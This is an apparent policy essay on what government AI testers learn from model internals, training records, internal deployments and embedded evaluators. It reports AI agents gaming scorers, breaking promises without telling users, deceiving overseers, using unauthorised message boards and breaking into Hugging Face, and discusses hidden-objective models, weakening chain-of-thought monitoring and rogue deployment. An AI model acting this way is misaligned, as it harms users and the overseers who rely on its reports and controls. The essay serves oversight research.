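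Testers still have reason to study a model's internals because black-box methods are becoming less effective. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reading a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than watching only its actions and answers, and testers can do this at the lowest level of access. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from AISI's pre-release tests that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than they expected. If a public body waits for white-box tools to become reliable before it asks for access, its black-box results may become much less informative in the meantime.

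### Where internal access helps most

Testers would gain most in measuring how a model tends to behave. At present they can report how often a model misbehaved in a test, and add that it may have known it was a test. If they could edit its reasoning and steer its activations, they could estimate how much that mattered. For o3 it nearly doubled the rate of covert action, while the effect seems to have been smaller for Anthropic's later models. Testers could then report a range, which is more useful to a minister than a single figure that could be badly wrong in an unknown direction. An interface on the developer's servers would be enough for most of this work if testers could choose their own probes.

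Testers would gain less, for now, in explaining why a model behaves as it does. Internal access is nearly essential for this, but the tools often give hints that need checking. The gain is clearest after something has gone wrong. Investigators of the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR could not run the main model involved, and according to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), neither its report nor OpenAI's mentions activations. When a cyber test at AISI led to unsanctioned attacks on real targets, AISI published its own study of why Mythos 5 had behaved that way. Anthropic also investigated, and Lindsey lists the case among those the interpretability team has put a lot of work into. A public tester without access to a model's internals must take the developer's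 word for the part of the explanation that depends on them, even when the incident happened on the tester's own computers.

Access to weights and internal activity would only slightly improve testers' knowledge of what a model can do, because drawing out an ability mostly takes better scaffolds, more tokens and more time. The main exception is sandbagging, where fine-tuning helps and probes can provide some evidence. A government worried about hidden abilities should probably ask for fine-tuning access and enough weeks to use it before it asks for the weights.

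Weights also contain a few traces of how the developer made the model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite experiments in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. It identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only ask the model questions. Testers would need both versions of a commercial model to do this, and they would still learn nothing about the methods the developer had tried and abandoned. They could learn even less about the developer's next model from a finished model's weights, because the next one may use different data and a different design.

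## What testers miss without sight of the training process

Two models can get the same score on a test even if one learned to solve the problems and the other saw the answers during training. Testers can't easily tell which is which from the weights, but they might be able to from the developer's records. These include the training data, reward signals, training environments, checkpoints, logs and whatever the developer kept from failed runs.

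### Questions that only the records can answer

The training data show whether test questions were among the texts the model learned from. Suppose that a model has memorised the answers to a share *c* of the questions, and that it can solve a share *s* of the rest through real ability. Its score is

score = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *s*

Testers can't tell from a score of 60% alone whether a model has memorised nothing and can solve 60% of the problems, or has memorised a fifth of the answers and can solve only half of the rest. AISI had this problem with GPT-6 Astra and could only warn that the model might have seen some of the mathematics questions. Private questions avoid the problem, but experts have to write them.

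Reward signals are the scores that graders gave the model's attempts. To interpret them, a tester also needs the graders' instructions and a list of what the graders could see. OpenAI's published Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, but only the reward signals show what training favoured. These records also show whether a grader could read the chain of thought. If it could, the model may have learned to leave out anything that lowered its score, and a tester reading its reasoning might not be able to tell whether this had happened.

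Training environments are the simulated workplaces, programming problems and other settings in which the model practises. If an honesty test resembles one of them, a good result may mean only that the model has learned to be honest in that situation. Checkpoints can also show whether later training removed a behaviour or only taught the model to show it less.

Logs record what happened during a run, such as how often the model cheated on a task and got a high score for it. Failed runs matter because developers choose which version to release. Suppose that a safety test wrongly passes a dangerous model one time in ten, and that the developer keeps retraining and retesting until a version passes. If ten versions are all dangerous, the chance that at least one of them passes is

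1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

A government that saw only the version that passed would think the result much stronger evidence than it is.

Apart from some checkpoints, governments seem to get little of this material.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover a model's secret aim. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes the results of this test, which is the earlier audit that Sheshadri and colleagues mention. The model aimed to please reward models, the graders that imitate people's preferences, by exploiting flaws it believed they had.

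*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the three stages of the training. In the first, the model learned from invented documents about 52 biases in reward models. These graders supposedly gave higher scores to answers that included chocolate in recipes, used unnecessary decimal places or ended by recommending a film. In the second stage, Marks and colleagues trained the model to act on 47 of the biases. They held back the other five to check whether it had learned a general aim or just 47 separate habits. In the third, they trained it to hide the aim from anyone who asked.

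None of the four teams knew at the start what aim the model had learned. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the three teams' success largely to samples of the training data.

If a team with access to the training data noticed chocolate in an odd place, it could search the data for chocolate and find documents that described this as one of many biases and explained what the biases had in common. A team without the data could collect strange habits for days without learning that they had a single cause, because the model would not reveal it.

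Even so, the fourth team might still have found clues. Marks and colleagues also gave the model the start of a passage about an assistant's strange behaviour and let it write the rest. The continuations revealed something about the biases 11.4% of the time, so twenty independent attempts would have had about a 91% chance of producing at least one clue. As in *AuditBench*, raw text completion could reveal what a model had been trained to hide.

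The experiment probably makes training data look more useful than it would be in a real audit. The documents more or less stated the secret, whereas a real developer is unlikely to have a file that explains its model's hidden flaw. A keyword search might find no trace of a tendency that emerged from millions of slightly misjudged rewards.

Four teams is also a very small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the team without the data. Because the other three teams had both the weights and the data, the result can't show how well a team would have done with only one of them.

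The replication used Llama 3.3 70B, with a simpler form of training in the second stage. The model learned to exploit the five biases that its training had left out, which suggests that it had picked up the general aim. It also kept the secret better than Marks and colleagues' model had. It hardly ever confessed in 100 automated attempts to make it do so, and the text-completion trick that had worked on the earlier model revealed almost nothing.

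A sparse autoencoder revealed a feature that became active whenever the model exploited one of the biases and when it read the documents that had taught it about them. But the same feature also responded to chemistry and to technology in general. Sheshadri and colleagues did not have teams compete, and they are unsure whether this clue would have helped a team. The replication therefore strengthens the case that questioning a model may not be enough, but it does not test how much access to the training data helps. Because the model and its data are public, someone else could now run that test by giving one team the data, another the weights and a third neither.

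### Graders that read the chain of thought

OpenAI has a policy against grading a model's chain of thought, because a model that loses points for incriminating thoughts may learn to stop writing them down. In 2026 it built a program to detect violations of this policy, ran it on the records of past training, and found that some of the graders used to reward its models had been able to read the reasoning. The mistake affected GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models, all of which OpenAI had already released.

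OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees that the mistake probably did little harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and OpenAI's measure of how well a monitor could follow the models' reasoning stayed about the same. The reviewer thought this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the discovery had caused.

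A government tester who had only the finished models could have run the same measure, found nothing unusual and never suspected a mistake.

The remaining doubt is about effects too small for OpenAI's methods to detect. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the model's attempts. The reviewer imagines that in one in a thousand of those, the model wrote that it wanted power and the grader marked it down, which would be about 15 attempts in every million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Whether so few penalties could teach a model not to write such thoughts depends partly on the size of the whole training run, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. The reviewer estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the training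 had suppressed worrying thoughts of some kind.

Redwood Research had unusually good access for an outsider. It discussed the draft with OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publication. Redwood still says the published evidence would not convince someone who assumed that OpenAI was reporting selectively. A government tester with the graders' settings, a sample of the logs and the size of the run could check the company's account instead of having to trust it or assume the worst.

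Anthropic made a similar mistake when it trained Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Graders could see the chain of thought in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. AISI's results on Mythos Preview's hacking ability don't depend on how the model learned to reason, so the mistake matters much less for those results than for using the model's written reasoning as evidence about its intentions.

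### How o3 came to side with its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used checkpoints to study a different effect of training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, looks at whether OpenAI's o3 was doing what its developers intended or what it thought a grader would reward. Ordinary tests can't distinguish the two when the grader rewards the intended behaviour, because the model will act the same way in both cases.

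The researchers therefore gave two copies of the model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish the work only by breaking the promise. The measure of how much the model cared about its grader was

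gap = broken promises when the grader wants the task done − broken promises when the grader wants honesty

The rates were 40% and 24% at an early checkpoint and 87% and 9% at a late one, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In one transcript, the late model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader would want the tests to pass, and broke its promise without telling the user.

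Ordinary tests could easily mislead a tester. If the model always believed that the grader wanted honesty, it would seem to have become more honest during training, since its rate of broken promises fell from 24% to 9%. But when it believed the opposite, the rate more than doubled.

The researchers also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. They fine-tuned 36 versions of each of four checkpoints and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks. As training went on, the models on average followed the grader more over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other authorities, the results changed much less. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents.

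The study covers a single training run, and the checkpoints had received no safety training, so it doesn't show how the released o3 would behave. Most of the tasks were short. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets of coding tasks, but results were mixed in the other two. The method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked. If testers used it on a new model and found no gap, they wouldn't know whether the model was indifferent to graders or the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

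A tester who could fine-tune only the finished model could run the same experiment, but would measure a single gap with no earlier figure to compare it with. Apollo needed the checkpoints to show that the gap grew during reinforcement learning. Apollo is an outside evaluator, so this is a good example of what access can achieve without a public lab, although an OpenAI researcher did most of the training for the experiments.

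Early checkpoints may also be easier to read than late ones. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about graders or overseers outside the task's scenario. It recommends studying this throughout training, because a model may later stop putting such thoughts in its chain of thought. Anthropic's records provide some evidence of such unwritten reasoning. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor on Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic steered that model's activations away from the idea of a grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

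Anthropic needed access to both the model's internals and the training episodes for these experiments. With only the finished model, a tester could have looked for the same signals but could not have seen them grow or measured what they contributed to the model's reward.

### Pretraining and unwritten reasoning

AISI warned in May 2026 that AI systems might become harder to oversee, and Taylor and colleagues have since tracked the decline in monitoring through pre-release tests. Those tests can show that one model hides more of its reasoning than another, but they give only weak evidence about which part of training caused the difference.

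OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses two indirect measures, since nobody can directly measure how much a monitor would miss. They are how well a model can solve problems without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains.

The first measure is closely connected to pretraining. Developers often summarise how well a base model predicts text by its perplexity, which comes from the penalties described earlier:

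perplexity = *e*^(average of −log *p*)

An average penalty of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among seven or eight tokens. OpenAI found that base models with lower perplexity, and so better predictions, led to models that could reason better without writing anything down. Some changes to a model's design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can improve the second skill, control over the chain of thought. OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning, though it accepts that both measures are imperfect.

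A government could use this finding as an early warning. A developer can measure perplexity as soon as pretraining ends, before turning the base model into an assistant. If AISI knew this figure and how earlier models' figures had related to unwritten reasoning, it could estimate, before receiving the next model, how much to rely on its chain of thought. It could then spend more of its limited testing time on other methods. The estimate would be rough, especially if the developer had also changed the model's design.

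Testers can't recover a base model's perplexity score from the finished assistant, because post-training changes the probabilities the model gives to each token. They would need the base model or the developer's records. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic have both released perplexity scores. The author asks every leading developer to follow OpenAI in publishing how those scores relate to the length of task its models can do without written reasoning.

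Astra shows why a single figure would not be enough. OpenAI's system card, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' chains of thought did. draganover cites press reports that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs the same layers several times and so can do more computation before writing each token. The decline could come from this design, better pretraining, the data, the rewards or some mixture of these. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to compare models that differ in one respect at a time, and only a few companies are likely to have such models at Astra's size.

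### What developers don't know about their own training

Sceptics of these records can point out that the companies don't fully understand their training either. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, begins with a section called "Intellect we don't fully understand". OpenAI released several models before it noticed what their graders had access to. Højmark and colleagues had the checkpoints and OpenAI's help, and still don't know why o3's shift towards its grader was weaker on some tasks. If the people who ran the training can't explain its results, a tester with a copy of the logs may not do much better.

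This objection is fair against the hope that records will explain why a model behaves as it does, but much weaker against questions of fact. Testers don't need a theory of deep learning to find out whether a grader could read the chain of thought, whether a test question was in the data, or how many versions failed a safety test before one passed. OpenAI's mistake went unnoticed in its records until someone wrote a program to look for it, and a public tester with the same records could have looked too. A second reader becomes more useful as developers make more mistakes.

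Answering questions about cause and effect often requires new training runs as well as old records. To find out whether the exposed reasoning had changed GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training and compared the results. It did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Testers could ask a company for such a rerun, but it might be expensive, and they would depend on the company to do it properly. They could run smaller experiments themselves on fully open models, whose makers publish the training data along with the weights.

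The records would also be hard to use. Testers would have to search the training data by computer and know what to search for. They might need the records of older models too. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones, which could pass on behaviors from much earlier training runs.

Companies could easily share some of the most useful facts. A short statement could give a base model's perplexity, what each grader was able to see, and how many versions the developer tested before choosing one. The full training data would be much harder to hand over, because they expose more of the company's methods and take far longer to study. But a statement is the developer's own account, and the errors at OpenAI and Anthropic show that it could be wrong even if everyone involved were honest. To understand the training first-hand, testers would need to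 be able to choose some of the claims and check them against the logs themselves.

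## What testers miss without internal research and unreleased models

Testers can ask for a model's training logs only if they know the model exists. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. AISI published its results six days after the announcement, so anyone who relied on them learned what the model could do at least 48 days after Anthropic's staff got access.

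A model can do harm before release, because staff use it on the company's own computers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model might set up unauthorised agents or tamper with its successor. A test just before release would come too late to prevent either.

Companies never release some of their models, so tests tied to release never cover them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran mostly on an internal model, which OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted. CAISI has tested unreleased models, but it is unclear whether companies meant to keep any of them internal. Apollo concludes that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to work inside the companies, but the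 dates support it.

### What companies know about their own research

Governments also need to know how quickly models will improve, which is hard to judge from a finished model. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, says that people outside the companies have little idea how much recent progress came from better data, better training methods, more reinforcement learning or simply larger models. As recently as 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3's design, data and training in detail, and in 2022 Google published measurements of how a model's abilities depended on computing power, data and design.

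The most important of these unknowns is probably how far AI is speeding up AI research itself. Suppose that AI does a share *f* of a company's research work *k* times as fast as people would, and that the rest takes as long as before. The whole then goes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

How much AI speeds up research depends on the share of the work it does (*f*) and how many times as fast as people it does that share (*k*). If *k* is 10, research goes about 1.8 times as fast when AI does half the work and about 5.3 times as fast when it does 90%. Testers can estimate *k* by timing a model on research tasks, but *f* depends on how the company organises its work and how long its staff wait for experiments to finish. Two companies could therefore get very different speedups from the same model, and a government with access only to the model could not tell which company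 had the larger one.

Outsiders have begun to check what companies say about the risks from automated research. METR reviewed Anthropic's own assessments of those risks in May and November 2026. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the November review prompted concern about how close the leading companies are to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more powerful AI without human help.

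Company staff also know about methods not yet used in products, and about accidents. OpenAI's agents started using unauthorised message boards during training in May 2026, two months before the break-in, but OpenAI disclosed this only after the break-in. An official who had known in May could have asked what the agents were using the boards for.

### METR's study of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the fullest outside study so far of AI use inside the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed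 with the company which secrets it could disclose, and wrote a public report on all four.

METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

METR judged the agents' capabilities using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

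To assess motive, METR collected incidents from published documents, the companies' private reports and cheating in its own tests. It found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task, or to seem to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case of an agent doing something egregious to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave or to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour. Government testers depend heavily on simulated situations to study a model's tendencies, a kind of evidence that METR largely set aside because it had real incidents to examine.

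The evidence on opportunity was more reassuring. Companies' monitors had caught many real cases of harmful behaviour, though the monitors varied in quality. The most advanced models also still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so a monitor that read this reasoning would probably work. METR could say this partly because the companies had told it about their models' designs, which did not allow long step-by-step reasoning without a written chain of thought. That may change, given press reports about Astra's design. The companies also said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both found that some graders could read it because of a mistake.

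METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. The word "plausibly" covers a wide range of probabilities, and the conclusion rests on judgement as well as measurement. But the report warned governments in May 2026 about agents inside the companies, about two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

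### How the companies could influence the report

METR acknowledges that any company could have left the pilot before approving the use of its information, and that METR would not have told the public. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company started and withdrew.

Companies could also redact or anonymise their information. METR promised to disclose this only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions, and it removed some interesting supporting details without noting the omission. Companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response, but the companies had no right to approve the report. METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit certain reports for approval.

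METR also held back by choice, because its work depends on good relationships with companies. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

These limits probably did little to weaken METR's general conclusion, since the details it mentions removing supported its main claims. They matter more to a government deciding what to do. An official would want to know which company had the worst monitoring, and METR deliberately avoided making that easy to see. The private reports may contain the answer, but governments did not necessarily receive them.

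### Investigating the Hugging Face break-in

After the break-in, OpenAI asked METR to investigate how its agents had behaved. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, according to the opening of their report, reproduced by beSpacific (2026). OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited them back twice because the first data had gaps. The company let the investigators see about 1,300 transcripts, which included raw chains of thought, and talk to staff.

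*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents behaved when OpenAI set them hacking exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym. On 8 July, one agent that had decided it had no legitimate way to solve its task opened a new message board, and more than 50 others posted there within a few hours. The agents soon found a way to cheat on any of the exercises. They then worried, mistakenly, that an automatic scorer would fail them if their cheating was clear, and spent days looking for ways to make their answers seem legitimate.

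One agent found login details for Hugging Face, and about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack that followed. Judging by their chains of thought, their most common reason for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Hugging Face could have found out from its own records what the attackers did, but not why. Tests of a single agent before release might also have missed the cheating, because so much of it depended on agents sharing their discoveries.

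The investigators also looked at what might have caused the agents' behavior. They estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs had no workable solution of the intended kind, according to a reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. A company can fix this specific problem, and testers have a reason to ask how many impossible tasks other companies set their agents.

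But the investigation covered almost nothing outside 7 to 13 July, even though the attack on OpenAI's own systems continued after that. OpenAI also excluded the questions a government would most want answered: how well its safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into the systems and whether its planned repairs were adequate.

Without access to the main model, the investigators could read what it had done but could not change the instructions or the scoring to see whether it would do the same again. They also had too many transcripts to read unaided, so they used about $400,000 worth of AI processing at OpenAI's expense. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this analysis, and it had also accounted for about 5% of the agents' activity. In one case, an AI analyst described an act without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. The investigators noticed and reviewed the case again, but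 they could not realistically repeat every analysis by hand.

Company records therefore made it possible to reconstruct much of what happened that week. They could not show whether the week was typical, because OpenAI chose the period and most of the material. A government that wanted to find out would need to be able to examine evidence from outside the agreed dates.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

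Investigators can rarely learn everything from written records, so they also depend on employees to tell them what a log means or which other records to request. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI for the investigation. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

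OpenAI said it had found clear violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not publish the details of the alleged violations or link them to METR.

The researchers dispute this account, and their explanations differ. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak was told in person, but not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Korbak replied, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed the three were fired for putting safety ahead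 of OpenAI's near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied any foul play in their dealings with METR.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, and it may be unable to explain the dismissal without revealing more secrets. But the effect on other staff depends partly on what they believe the reason was. If they think a colleague was dismissed over conversations with an evaluator, and do not know which conversations broke the rules, their safest choice is to say as little as possible. Evaluators would then get the documents they request but fewer suggestions about what to request.

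The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI did not end the work, and in November it agreed to give METR a place in a new programme for outside assessors. That programme restricts contact with staff, but nothing made public shows that the dismissals were the reason.

### Assessing companies instead of models

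One remedy, which METR's pilot suggests, is to assess each company at regular intervals, whether or not it is about to release anything. This would cover models that never go on sale and the monitors and rules around them. METR carried out a second exercise between August and October 2026 and now recommends that outsiders examine a company's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is accelerating its research.

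Testers can miss changes that happen between assessments. OpenAI's agents started using the message boards in May, after the period covered by METR's first exercise and before its second. Anthropic has proposed that developers publish a risk report at least every six months, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Fist and colleagues say that AI capabilities are doubling about every seven months in software and every five in cybersecurity. At those rates, capabilities would grow by a factor of about 1.8 in software and 2.3 in cybersecurity over the six months between reports.

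Maheshwari and colleagues want a developer to write a report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, explaining why this is safe. They offer a single template that would satisfy several of the laws that already require reports on internal use. A government would at least learn that such a model existed, but officials would need some way to check the report because the developer would write it.

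METR also wants companies to log incidents systematically, and independent researchers to investigate the worst ones or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Company-wide logs would help because outsiders in both the pilot and the Hugging Face investigation saw mostly what companies had selected for them.

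### Evaluators inside the labs

A more ambitious remedy is to put outside evaluators in the company's offices, with access similar to that of its staff. In September 2026 several company leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, promised to do this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for American legislation. Another was speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A government could hardly enforce such limits without knowing how fast internal research was going.

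Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wanted outsiders to examine the information and publish their conclusions. It hopes the evaluators will come to understand as much as the company does. If this works, METR will know far more about Anthropic than a pre-release tester could.

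OpenAI's programme, announced in November, is more limited. It involves METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour. Depending on the project, they can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and discuss them with the responsible staff. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR plans to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, partly to study whether models try to undermine human control during internal use.

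This would answer many of the questions that pre-release tests leave open, but the assessors will have much less freedom than employees. If a person whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said of staff, "They help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

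Apollo also cannot publish something it learned in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, and how redactions affect its conclusions. This improves on METR's pilot, in which the public might not have learned that something was redacted or even that a company had withdrawn.

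Independence is another difficulty. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, says that evaluators should keep full editorial control and have no other significant commercial business with the company. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part of the programme looks a lot like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That work could make the models safer, but a government would learn little from it unless Goodfire published the results or shared them with officials.

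### What governments know about AI-driven research

None of the evaluators in these programmes is a government body. METR is a partner of AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office, so some of what it learns may improve government testing. But confidentiality agreements could stop it from sharing the most useful facts, and anything it did share would be second-hand.

Fist and colleagues want Congress to let CAISI place its own staff inside frontier companies, where they could follow major research projects, internal deployments and how each company manages risk. They think the US government cannot fully keep up with the automation of AI research without something like this. They recommend a budget of at least $84 million a year, more than eight times the roughly $10 million CAISI was due to receive in 2026. By comparison, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

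Placing officials in the companies may be practical because there are so few companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that a government could assess them faster than a new industry of private assessors could. It also criticises a proposal for compulsory CAISI tests before release that would let developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. Even if CAISI met every deadline, such tests would show it little of what companies do with models they keep for internal use.

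Officials inside a company would still have to decide what to count. The number of lines of code that AI writes, for example, is a poor measure of research speed if staff spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Officials would need records of how long whole projects took before and after the company adopted a new model, and would have to allow for changes in staff and computing power. A few months on site might be enough to learn which figures were misleading, but a single visit probably wouldn't be.

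### What a public lab would know about its rivals

A public lab would have no more right to see the companies' internal models and incident records than the companies have to see each other's. Anthropic builds models as advanced as any in the world, but that does not give it access to OpenAI's message boards or unreleased models. METR could compare evidence from four companies without building a model of its own because all four agreed to provide it.

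Fist and colleagues think that most or all frontier companies in the United States and China probably understand the industry's general technical trends well, even though outsiders do not. A public lab that kept up with these companies might therefore recognise that a new method was about to produce a large improvement, and could warn ministers before any company announced it.

The lab could also measure how much AI sped up its own research, and question companies that claimed a much larger or smaller effect. The comparison would be rough, because the companies have stronger unreleased models, more computing power and different ways of dividing the work. In the calculation above, a public lab in which AI did half the research would measure a speed-up of 1.8 times, and might not realise that the speed-up was almost three times as large at a company using the same model for 90% of its research.

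A public lab would help least with incidents. If a British lab had been training a large model in May 2026, its staff might have learned to watch for agents that communicated with each other, and could have warned others to do the same. But they could not have known that agents at OpenAI were already communicating with each other.

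## How far governments can depend on access that others control

A tester with deep access to a model in March may have no access to its successor in September, so deep access is not necessarily dependable. A government could reasonably prefer shallow but dependable access over deep access that a company or a foreign official can suddenly withdraw.

If a testing body has a 95% chance of getting each new model before release, its chance of getting all of the next ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. This calculation assumes that every model is equally likely to be refused, but companies and governments will probably hold back the models with the most dangerous abilities, which testers most need to see. A high count of completed tests can therefore make access look more dependable than it is.

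### The American review

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of new models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that national security officials were to build a classified test and any model above a secret threshold would become a "covered frontier model". The government could then ask a participating developer for up to 30 days of access to the model before its first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

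Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the 20 in the European Code of Practice and much longer than the week or so that outside testers have sometimes had. But 30 days is a maximum, and the access is for American agencies.

The director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation objects that nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. It wants publicly funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the models first and leave the final decision to the agencies. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on developers for funding. The testing framework that followed in August is unpublished, so foreign governments can't tell in advance which models will go through the American review.

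In June the US government abruptly imposed export controls on Anthropic for two and a half weeks. On 9 June Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Three days later it suspended access to both, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, says the Commerce Department was worried that users could bypass the models' guardrails.

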